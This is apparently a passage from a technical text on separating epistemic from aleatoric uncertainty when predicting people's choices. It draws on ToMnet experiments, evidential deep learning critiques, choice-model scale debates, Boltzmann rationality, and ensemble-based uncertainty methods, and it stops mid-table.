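The simplest ToMnet experiment shows how much a single output can hide. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever the state of the maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Its parameter α controls how even the lists are. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent strongly favors one action, though the favorite differs from agent to agent. With α = 3, most agents use all five actions fairly often.

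The researchers called each such population a species and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each. Each network received zero to ten past episodes, each with a single action, and predicted the agent's first action in a new maze. They left out the mental-state net because these agents had no changing state of mind to infer.

The exact Bayesian answers are easy to work out if α applies to each of the five actions, which is the usual convention. After n observed actions, of which k were a particular action, the probability that the agent takes that action next is

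(α + k) / (5α + n)

Before any observation, the predicted probability of every action is 1/5 in both species, so the total uncertainty is log 5, or 1.609 nats. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of an agent's true probabilities, which equals ψ(5α + 1) − ψ(α + 1), where ψ is the digamma function. For α = 3, this is 1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/15, or 1.485 nats.

| | α = 0.01 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for each action before any observation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
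| Total uncertainty | 1.609 nats | 1.609 nats |
| Aleatoric part | 0.063 nats | 1.485 nats |
| Epistemic part | 1.546 nats (96%) | 0.125 nats (8%) |
| Probability that one observed action recurs | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the same action after five in a row | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Epistemic part after one observed action | 0.152 nats | 0.117 nats |

A well-trained network for either species should therefore start with the same five numbers, even though one observation would remove about 90% of the epistemic uncertainty in the first species and 6% in the second. The trained ToMnets approximated the exact Bayesian predictions, and their character embeddings arranged the agents by their most frequent actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues write that this result should be unsurprising given earlier findings on meta-learning.

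Each network also made worse predictions for agents from species it had not trained on. The formula shows how much worse an ideal predictor would do if it were specialized for the wrong species. After one observed action, a predictor specialized for α = 0.01 assigns a 96% probability to the agent repeating that action. If the agent comes from the α = 3 species, the correct probability is 25%. The expected log-loss is then 3.50 nats, compared with 1.60 for the correct predictor and 1.61 for a uniform guess. The opposite mistake increases the loss by less. A predictor specialized for α = 3 has an expected loss of 1.40 nats on a nearly deterministic agent from the α = 0.01 species, compared with 0.21 for the correct predictor.

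The figures of 96% and 8% thus describe a population as well as an agent. They hold for agents from the species in the training data, and the output gives no indication that an agent may come from elsewhere.

A broader training set partly solves this problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another ToMnet on a mixture of the two species, and it learned to infer which species it was observing. If the species are equally common, the exact probability of a repeat after one action is 0.61, halfway between 0.96 and 0.25. A second identical action makes the nearly deterministic species more likely and raises the prediction for that action to 0.84. If the second action is different, that species becomes very unlikely, and the prediction for the first action falls to about 0.25. Before the first action, however, the output is still 1/5 for each action.

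### Predictors trained on human choices

The same problem arises in networks trained on human behavior. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews models that predict what proportion of participants will choose each of two gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles for training, models from psychologists and economists generally beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With a later dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network outperformed all existing psychological theories.

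That later comparison measured squared error against the group's choice rate. The best prediction under squared error is again an average, which hides whether each participant is indifferent or the group is divided. A ToMnet can at least distinguish these cases once it has observed the individual, but a model whose only input is the pair of gambles makes the same prediction for everyone, no matter how many of their choices it was trained on.

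*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent predictor, a large language model, as a foundation model of human cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the model is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of human behavior in psychology experiments. The LAPITHS paper questions how far good predictions show that a model works like a human mind.

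Fine-tuning a language model normally means minimizing log-loss on the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If Centaur's developers applied this loss to the participants' recorded choices, then the argument of Ortega and colleagues applies, and the model's probability for a choice averages over all the kinds of participant who might have produced the text so far. With real people and finite data, the model can only approximate the ideal average. But even a perfect match would not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because it would give only one probability per option.

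### Distributions over distributions

An obvious fix is to have the network output a distribution over probability distributions, called a second-order distribution, instead of a single probability per action. Evidential learning does this. For the random agents, the network could output the five parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Before any observation, it would output five values of 0.01 for one species and five values of 3 for the other. Both outputs give each action a 1/5 chance, but the parameters also determine how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric.

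*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) uses this approach to predict clicks on search results and recommendations. The model assumes that a person clicks on an item if they look at its position in the list and find the item attractive. It outputs a distribution, instead of a single estimate, for the probability of each of these two events.

The difficulty is in the training. The data contain people's acts but never the probabilities behind them, so the loss has to compare a second-order distribution Q with a single act a. A common choice is to average the ordinary loss over Q:

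L(Q, a) = E[−log p(a)], where p is drawn from Q

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that minimising this loss produces false certainty. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over Q is at least as high as the loss of Q's average prediction. The network can therefore lower its loss by putting all of Q's weight on that average. With coin tosses, the minimum is a point mass at the observed rate of heads, whether the data contain ten tosses or a million.

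The random agents show how strong this incentive can be. Before any observation, a predictor can report a point mass on the uniform distribution, as if every agent chose among the five actions uniformly at random. This report has an expected loss of 1.609 nats. The truthful report has an expected loss of 1.752 nats for the α = 3 species and about 80 nats for the α = 0.01 species. The loss is so high for the α = 0.01 species because most of the truthful report's weight lies on policies that almost never take the observed action.

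The alternative is to apply the loss to the average prediction, as −log E[p(a)]. The truthful report then scores no better or worse than the others, because the two Dirichlet distributions and the point mass have the same average and all score 1.609 nats. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen et al., 2024) reports theorems by Jürgens and colleagues showing that averaging the loss leads to a point mass when there is no penalty term, and that applying the loss to the average leaves the best second-order distribution undetermined.

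### Adding a penalty for certainty

To prevent the collapse to a point mass, developers add a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as Q moves away from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues require that a good loss function make the reported uncertainty fall on average as data accumulate and make Q eventually settle on the true probabilities. They prove that the penalized loss fails the first requirement if λ is too small and the second if λ is too large. Their theorems do not rule out a range of λ in between that meets both requirements, though they argue that tighter bounds would narrow it.

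They also simulated a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, using a squared-error loss. They measured the spread of Q by its entropy over 1,000 small intervals, which is 0 bits for a point mass and about 9.97 bits for a uniform distribution. The table gives their averages after 10,000 tosses. The last row is a normal approximation to the entropy of the exact Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior.

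| Penalty weight λ | Fair coin | 5% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.00001 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.44 bits | 3.21 bits |
| 0.5 | 4.37 bits | 4.36 bits |
| 1 | 4.94 bits | 4.85 bits |
| 10 | 6.53 bits | 6.36 bits |
| Exact posterior | 4.37 bits | 3.17 bits |

For a given λ, the network gives nearly the same uncertainty for both coins. The exact posterior is much narrower for the 5% coin, because its tosses vary less and so determine its bias more precisely. Setting λ to 0.5 gives the right width for the fair coin but more than twice the right width for the 5% coin. A λ of 0.1 is about right for the 5% coin but too small for the fair one. Because the correct λ depends on how random the coin is, a developer who wanted correct estimates for people would have to choose λ according to each person's randomness, which is part of what the split is meant to measure.

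Bengs and colleagues suggest that λ could shrink as data accumulate, but they point out that the developer would then control the reported uncertainty from outside.

### Why a different loss function doesn't help

A proper scoring rule is a loss under which honest reporting is an optimal strategy, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log-loss is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that second-order distributions seem to have no strictly proper counterpart. They describe the conditions in their theorem for classification as "not entirely exhaustive", but a short argument covers the strict case for any loss. If the network's actual belief is Q and it reports R, its expected loss is

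E[ Σ p(a) L(R, a) ] = Σ p̄(a) L(R, a)

where the expectation is over p drawn from Q, and p̄ is Q's average prediction. The right side depends on Q only through p̄. Two beliefs with the same average therefore have the same best report, and that report can't be the uniquely best one for both. The two species of random agents are such a pair, as are Ana and Ben.

Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to predicting probabilities from data that contain only outcomes. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, with a prior that will influence the answer. Their argument applies when the loss scores a report against one act at a time. Several acts by the same person contain the missing information, as in the example of Ana, who had a 39% chance of ordering tea five days running.

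### Evidential estimates as a heuristic

Defenders of evidential learning reply that an estimate can be useful without being exact. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis concede that a point mass also maximizes the training objective of their click model. They cite *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert et al., 2022) for the view that practitioners should treat the method as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty. They also report that their model captured epistemic uncertainty when predicting on unseen data. Shen and colleagues similarly find that evidential methods can perform well on practical tasks even though they quantify uncertainty poorly. Accounting for uncertainty about the weights improves these methods but takes more computation.

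*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes evidential measures of epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. A relative measure might be enough to choose which of several customers to ask, but it can't show whether asking is worth the interruption. Even the ranking is doubtful when people differ in how randomly they act, since the simulated networks gave almost equal uncertainty for two coins whose exact uncertainties differ by more than one bit.

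*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) still lists these criticisms as fundamental limitations of existing methods. Its title suggests another repair, basing the Dirichlet distribution's parameters on the density of the data. Density can show that an input is unlike the training examples, which bears on uncertainty about the weights, but it is a poor guide to uncertainty about the person. Every customer in the training data starts with an empty record, so an empty record is among the most familiar inputs, even though it contains no evidence about what the customer likes.

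## What a person's choices can reveal about their randomness

Several choices by the same person can show how random that person is, which no single choice can do. But even a long record does not reveal why the person is inconsistent. In the Boltzmann choice model, weak preferences and careless choosing have exactly the same effect on behavior, so distinguishing them requires further assumptions or another kind of data.

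### Strength of preference and consistency

With two options, the probability of picking the better one depends on β multiplied by the difference in reward. If β is 1 and the difference is 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. If β is 2 and the difference is 1, it is also 88%. Watching the person repeat this choice a thousand times would give a good estimate of that probability, but it wouldn't show which pair of numbers produced it.

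Suppose a careless person with a strong preference and a more careful person with a weaker one both pick the worse option 12% of the time. A system that only has to predict their choices doesn't need to tell them apart, since the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.53 bits for both. The difference matters when the system has to judge what the choice is worth to each person. If the options differ in reward by 2 for the careless person and by 1 for the careful one, they lose an average of 0.24 and 0.12 per choice through mistakes, so help with choosing is worth twice as much to the careless person.

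Varying the price can separate how strongly customers prefer tea from how consistently they choose it, if we assume that a dollar matters equally to each of them. Suppose two customers each order tea 88% of the time when tea and coffee cost the same. The first becomes indifferent when tea costs $1 more than coffee, and the second when it costs $2 more. Measured in dollars, the first customer has a difference in reward of 1 and a β of 2, and the second has a difference of 2 and a β of 1. But if the first customer is poorer and a dollar matters twice as much to them, the two customers prefer tea equally strongly and are equally consistent.

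### The dispute over taste and scale

Researchers who model consumer choice call the consistency of a person's choices "scale", and they disagree about whether choice data can separate differences in scale from differences in taste. The usual model, mixed logit, gives each consumer their own weights on a product's attributes, such as price and quality, and typically assumes the weights follow a normal distribution across the population. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) adds a personal scale factor that multiplies all of a consumer's weights. Consumers with a lower factor choose more randomly.

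The paper compares the models on ten data sets from experiments in which people chose between described options, including medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays and charge cards. On two of the three statistical criteria, a model with a scale factor performed best in all ten data sets. The scale factor helped the model fit both people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people who seemed to choose nearly at random. Scale alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the medical and phone data than in the rest, and the paper tentatively suggests that consistency varies more when the options are complex.

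Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that choices do not determine the scale of a person's randomness. If people differ only in scale, their choices look the same as if all their weights rose and fell in proportion. Hess and Rose argued in their 2012 paper, *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, that this equivalence undermines attempts to separate differences in scale from differences in weights. They accept that people probably do differ in scale, but a mixed logit model already allows for this if its weights can be correlated, because a shared scale factor is just one source of correlation. They attribute any better fit of the newer models to a more flexible distribution of weights.

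Suppose that scale, meaning how consistently a person chooses, and tastes both follow lognormal distributions. Suppose also that the logarithms of two weights, one on the type of drink and one on price, each have a variance of 1 across customers and a covariance of 0.6. One explanation is that the logarithm of scale varies between customers with a variance of 0.6, and that their tastes for drinks and for low prices are unrelated. Another is that all customers are equally consistent, and those who care more about the drink also tend to care more about the price. Both explanations give the same distribution of weights and therefore the same probability for every possible set of choices.

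The criticism applies more to explaining behavior than to predicting it. If the extra flexibility gives a more accurate distribution of the weights, it also gives a more accurate split, because the split depends only on how random each person's choices are. Hess and Rose also accept that other data could separate scale from taste, and cite a 2011 model by Hess and Stathopoulos in which the same scale factor has to explain both the choices and a separate set of measurements. Models that tie scale to a recorded feature of the respondent or the choice also avoid their main objection, although such a feature may also reflect differences in taste.

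### When any goal fits the behavior

The Boltzmann model assumes a fixed rule for how rewards turn into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns rewards into behavior, including all the person's biases. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behavior alone.

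"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first shows that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. A customer who always orders tea may love tea and choose well, hate tea and reliably choose what they hate, or want nothing at all and order out of habit. More observation can't show which explanation is true, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

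Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't separate a person's wants from their mistakes. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The program for the simplest pair that fits the behavior needs only a short addition to run the planner and obtain the behavior, and another to define a new reward that is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Together with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, this new reward describes a person who wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The description is absurd, but it is hardly longer than the simplest one possible. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner describes a person with the opposite wants and the same behavior, at almost no extra length.

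The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which these additions are short. The paper conjectures that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases is longer than the absurd ones, and its arguments for this are qualitative. One is that a sensible account would have to specify the size of each bias in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about wants or rationality that behavior alone can't supply. One such assumption in the Boltzmann model is that β is zero or more. If β could be negative, a β of −1 with a difference in reward of −2 would also predict 88%. Their result limits what a system can conclude about a person's wants, but it does not prevent the system from predicting the person's behavior or measuring how much that behavior varies.

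### Asking the same question twice

The most direct way to measure a person's randomness is to give them the same choice more than once. Suppose people answer a question twice, and 60% of all answers are A. If everyone has a fixed preference, each person's two answers will match 100% of the time. If everyone instead picks A with 60% probability on each occasion, the two answers will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

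Most populations will fall somewhere in between. Let p be one person's probability of picking A. Their two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², provided that the answers are independent once p is known. Averaging this over a population in which the mean of p is 0.6 gives

agreement = 0.52 + 2 Var(p)

so that

Var(p) = (agreement − 0.52) / 2

For a different overall share m, the constant 0.52 becomes m² + (1 − m)². If A counts as 1 and B as 0, a single answer from a randomly chosen person has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Subtracting Var(p), the variance between people, leaves the part that comes from each person's own randomness.

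| Rate of agreement | Variance between people | Variance from each person's randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 0 |

For a person with no record, the middle column is the epistemic uncertainty and the right column is the aleatoric uncertainty, both measured as variance. The calculation doesn't use the Boltzmann model or any theory of what people want, but it does need a reasonably large sample. With 100 people and a 75% rate of agreement, the standard error of the variance between people is about 0.02.

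Two choices per person are not enough to determine how many bits of uncertainty are aleatoric and how many are epistemic. Suppose half of customers have a 95% chance of ordering tea and half have a 5% chance, and they order coffee otherwise. Two orders from the same customer then match 90.5% of the time. The rate is the same in a population where 81% of customers never vary, half of them drinking tea and half coffee, and the other 19% toss a coin for each order. But the aleatoric part is 0.29 bits in the first population and 0.19 in the second. A third order from each customer would not distinguish the populations either. With four orders, 81.5% of customers in the first and 83.4% in the second order the same drink every time, so telling the populations apart would take thousands of customers.

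The formula also describes a population and does not classify its individual members. A person who answers A twice may have a fixed preference, but someone who picks A 60% of the time will also answer A twice 36% of the time. Even a precise estimate of p for one person would reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward.

### Memory, variety and changed minds

People may remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent or save effort. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of picking A, but half of them repeat their first answer when asked again. The rate of agreement rises from 52% to 76%, and the formula gives a variance between people of 0.12. Half of the uncertainty then looks epistemic, even though there are no lasting differences between people to learn about. Leaving more time or placing other questions between repetitions reduces the effect of memory but gives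 people's tastes more time to change.

A liking for variety can make predictable choices look random. A customer who deliberately alternates between tea and coffee never orders the same drink twice in a row, so their orders look more random than coin tosses. If enough customers do this, the estimated variance between people falls below zero, which is impossible for a true variance and shows that the orders are not independent. If fewer customers alternate, the estimate is lower than it should be but gives no such warning. Each of these customers' orders is easy to predict from the previous one, but a model that treats orders as independent draws will class the variation as aleatoric.

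People also change their answers for reasons other than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed over the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can alter what people say about their own values. Such changes are a poor measure of randomness because the circumstances differed.

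The result therefore depends on what counts as the same question. Suppose, as before, that five days in nine are cold, and that Ben orders one drink on 95% of cold days and the other on 95% of warm days. Two of his orders from cold days will match 90.5% of the time. Over all days he orders his cold-day drink 55% of the time, so two orders from randomly chosen days will match 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of the time. Both figures are correct, but only the first is relevant to a café that knows the temperature.

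### Consistent mistakes that look like noise

Repetition matters most when people keep making the same mistake. Ho and Griffiths recount that psychologists since the 1970s have documented many ways people's decisions violate the axioms of rational choice, often in patterns tied to particular situations. The Boltzmann model, however, treats every departure from the best option as an independent random error.

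Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Given the known goal of getting to work quickly, a Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day. The model's probability for an action depends only on the present situation, so past actions carry no information about future ones, and all the model's uncertainty is aleatoric by construction.

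If the model could revise the goal, it might infer that the person enjoys route A. This would correct the prediction, but possibly for the wrong reason, since the person may not know that B is shorter. A system that planned their journeys using that inference would keep choosing the slower route.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation, and the model assigns it a prior probability proportional to

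exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person has a single policy and keeps to it. Observing an action then changes the probability of every policy, and the prediction for the next action is an average over those that remain plausible. After four days of route A, the model expects route A on the fifth. The person's habit has moved from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part, where observation can reduce it.

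How far it moves also depends on the model's assumed distribution of action probabilities. Before taking rewards into account, the model draws the probabilities in each situation from a Dirichlet distribution, as in the experiment with random agents in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a small parameter, 0.2, partly because it makes past actions more informative about future ones. To make predictions quickly, they trained a neural network as a meta-learned predictor. They generated thousands of simulated players from the model and trained the network to predict each player's next action from the actions so far.

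The policy model was tested on records of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, although it was trained without human data and had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. In the paper's example from each layout, a player returns to the same situation several times and makes the same poor move. The policy model learns to predict that move, while the ordinary model continues to predict a different one.

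In a simpler simulated task, Laidlaw and Dragan set how often each agent went around an obstacle in its usual direction. The policy model was most successful with the most consistent agents. It also did better than the ordinary model with agents that picked a direction at random each time, but for an unrelated reason. The ordinary model predicted that these agents would turn back partway, which they never did.

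These results are good evidence that part of what the Boltzmann model treats as noise is habit. But they come from a game with a known objective, and the paper leaves the harder problem of inferring rewards from biased behavior to future work. The policy model also assumes that people are close to optimal, so it may fail for someone who plays very badly. When the researchers used the model to train artificial partners for a simulated human player, partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't. Better predictions of a person's habits did not lead to better adaptation, possibly because partners with memory are harder to train.

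### When β measures the model's errors

If a system estimates β from behavior, any errors in the rest of the model will distort the estimate. Suppose the café's model treats it as certain that Ana prefers tea, but she orders coffee on 19 days out of 20. If β can't be negative, the value that best fits her orders is zero, which means the model treats her choices as random even though they are very consistent.

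Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) deliberately use this effect in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They studied a small drone that has to fly across a room without hitting a person walking there. The drone's model assumes that the person will take the most direct path to a known goal, and β controls how closely they keep to it. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" because a low value may only mean that the model doesn't explain what the person is doing.

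The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever it observes the person's movement. It gives older evidence less weight, so its confidence can change during a single walk. While the person heads straight for the goal, high values become more likely and the predicted path stays narrow. When the person turns aside, low values become more likely and the prediction spreads out, so the drone keeps a greater distance.

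The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the model was complete, the three methods performed about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while the drone came closer to the person with either fixed value. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the methods were about equally safe, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone.

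Whether a wide prediction reflects a random person or a bad model matters little for collision avoidance, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to ask a question. A person who steps around a spill is acting with a clear purpose, and a map that showed the spill would make their path predictable. If a designer reads a low β as aleatoric uncertainty, the system will treat the person as unpredictable when it has the most to learn. Fisac and colleagues suggest instead that the robot use a fall in β to decide when to re-estimate the rest of its model. They also describe how a robot can estimate β and the person's goal together. Surprising behavior then partly changes the robot's estimate of the goal, though the robot can only consider goals already on its list.

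### The cost of assuming the wrong β

Many systems set β to 1 or some other convenient value instead of estimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this in simulations where a robot learned which colors of square a person wanted it to visit on a grid. The person could demonstrate a path, compare two paths, or stop the robot partway along one. The researchers scored the robot by how much reward it lost when it acted on what it had learned.

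When the simulated person made many mistakes, a robot that had estimated β from data did about as well as one that knew the true value, and much better than one that assumed a β of 1. Setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low, and the paper gives three mathematical reasons. If the person never errs, the true reward remains a best explanation of their choices at any assumed β. A higher assumed β makes the robot more certain of its conclusions. When the person does make a mistake, the probability that the robot's model assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

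For example, suppose one of two options is better by 1 unit, the robot doesn't know which, and the person picks one.

| True β | Assumed β | Chance that the person picked the better option | Robot's stated confidence | Log-loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 62% | 95% | 0.52 nats |
| 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 62% | 0.31 nats |

The robot in the first row has mistaken aleatoric uncertainty for knowledge and will stop asking questions too soon. The robot in the second row will ask more questions than it needs to, which wastes the person's time but is easier to correct.

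The advice to guess low has an exception. Ghosal and colleagues found that a low guess could also impair learning when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. In one test, the simulated person was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons, and it learned much better when it used the correct values to choose its requests. Even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback, comparisons were more informative at low values and demonstrations at high ones. An unreliable demonstrator chooses among many possible paths, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can offer two informative options.

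Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with consistent biases that no value of β describes exactly. Estimating β helped with people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not with people who were too optimistic about outcomes. In one extreme case of short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model reproduced the behavior almost perfectly, but the robot still couldn't identify the reward because many other rewards explained the behavior equally well. A close fit to someone's choices is therefore weak evidence that a system has correctly inferred what they want.

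To estimate β, the researchers gave the person a known reward to pursue. Only β was then left to explain the person's errors, so it was no longer confounded with the size of the reward. In a study with seven people, they estimated β from four assigned rewards and tested the robot on a fifth. The estimate improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, where the participants were already close to optimal, and it helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The method is limited by the small sample and because people may be more or less careful with an assigned goal than with their own. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to obtain β in practice is an open question.

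Knowing the error rate in advance solves the same problem in a different way. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, and reversed each intended move with a fixed probability that the players' model included. If that probability is 10% and a player starts out 95% sure that the other means to cooperate, then after seeing a defection they should still be 68% sure that the other meant to cooperate. This reasoning helped against an opponent that copied the player's last move, but when both players used it, cooperation collapsed as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%.

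## Computing the split with ensembles and Bayesian networks

The entropy identity averages over several candidate predictions, but a single trained network gives only one. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that a predictor that outputs one distribution represents no uncertainty about whether that distribution is correct, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero by construction. The usual remedy is to get predictions for the same input from several networks that all fit the training data, and measure how much the predictions differ.

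### From several predictions to two numbers

Suppose that M networks each give a probability distribution over a person's next act. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the M distributions and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each distribution separately and average the M results. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part.

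For example, suppose five networks predict whether a customer will order tea and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The first four predictions have an entropy of 0.469 bits each and the last has 1 bit, for an average of 0.575 bits. The remaining 0.425 bits are the epistemic part, which comes from the networks' disagreement. If all five networks gave 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would be epistemic because the networks would agree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote a similar example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%.

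Variance can replace entropy, as it did in the calculation from repeated answers. If network m gives an option the probability p_m, and the average over the networks is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m) + (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the last is the epistemic part, the variance of the networks' predictions.

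| | Networks giving 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 | Networks all giving 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 0.575 bits | 1 bit |
| Epistemic part | 0.425 bits | 0 bits |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.122 | 0.25 |
| Epistemic part | 0.128 | 0 |

The epistemic share in the first column is 42% by entropy and 51% by variance. Both figures are correct, but a threshold chosen for one measure won't suit the other.

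### Where the predictions come from

In principle, the predictions should come from the Bayesian posterior over the network's weights, which gives each possible setting of the weights a probability based on the training data. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a modern network, so developers use approximations.

To build an ensemble, a developer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the computation needed for training usually limits ensembles to between five and ten networks. If all the networks train on the same data, they differ only because of randomness in the training procedure. To also learn how its predictions depend on which customers happen to be in its records, a café chain would have to train each network on a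 different sample of customers.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and the developer leaves it on when making predictions. Each run then uses a slightly different network, so the predictions vary. The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss to estimate how far each weight could plausibly move. It then draws sets of weights from that distribution.

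These methods are hard to apply to large language models. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) observe that ensembles require training several models, dropout needs a suitable architecture, and the Laplace approximation needs training data that developers of language models rarely release. They instead measure how sensitive the predicted probability is to small changes in the weights. If g is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights, the variance of the prediction is approximately gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix leaves the squared length of g, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

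| Method | Work required | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Train M networks and run them all | Networks from different random starts vary as the posterior does |
| Dropout | Train one network and run it M times | Switching off random units imitates the posterior |
| Laplace approximation | Train one network, estimate the curvature of its loss, then run M sampled versions | The posterior is roughly normal around the trained weights |
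| Gradient norm | Run one network forward and backward once | All weights are equally uncertain and vary independently |

The gradient norm relies on a strong assumption, but estimating Σ from the wrong data can be worse. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a text classifier on 20 newsgroups and then estimated Σ from one group of topics at a time. Each estimate understated the uncertainty on the topics it came from, and the identity matrix ranked the test examples more accurately than any of them. On small synthetic problems, the method's rankings correlated with those of a much slower reference method at between 0.44 and 0.99. The combined estimate predicted whether a language model's answers were correct only modestly on one set of questions, scoring 0.63 where 0.5 is chance, and scored close to chance on another.

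The gradient norm also has no natural scale. Setting Σ to the identity drops an unknown constant, so we can use the result to rank customers by epistemic uncertainty but not to calculate what share of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

### Five networks and a stranger

All these methods measure uncertainty about the weights. If a network is trained on one person's record alone, its weights contain all its information about that person, so uncertainty about the weights includes uncertainty about the person. A meta-learned predictor's weights instead describe how to make predictions for anyone in the population, and its information about an individual comes from the record it receives as input.

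In the ToMnet example with nearly deterministic agents, the correct prediction for an unfamiliar agent is 1/5 for each action. Five well-trained networks will therefore all predict 1/5. Because they don't disagree, the calculated epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though ignorance of the agent is greatest at this point.

Writing w for the weights and θ for the person's tendencies, the entropy of the next act given the record divides into three parts:

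H[a] = I(a; w) + E[ I(a; θ | w) ] + E[ H[a | θ, w] ]

The uncertainty in a prediction has three parts: uncertainty about the weights, uncertainty about the person, and the person's own randomness. Each network outputs only an average over the possible people. An ensemble can therefore isolate the uncertainty about the weights, but its "aleatoric" term is the sum of the other two parts. The table gives the figures for an ensemble of perfectly trained networks predicting a nearly deterministic agent.

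| | Before any observation | After one observed action |
|---|---|---|
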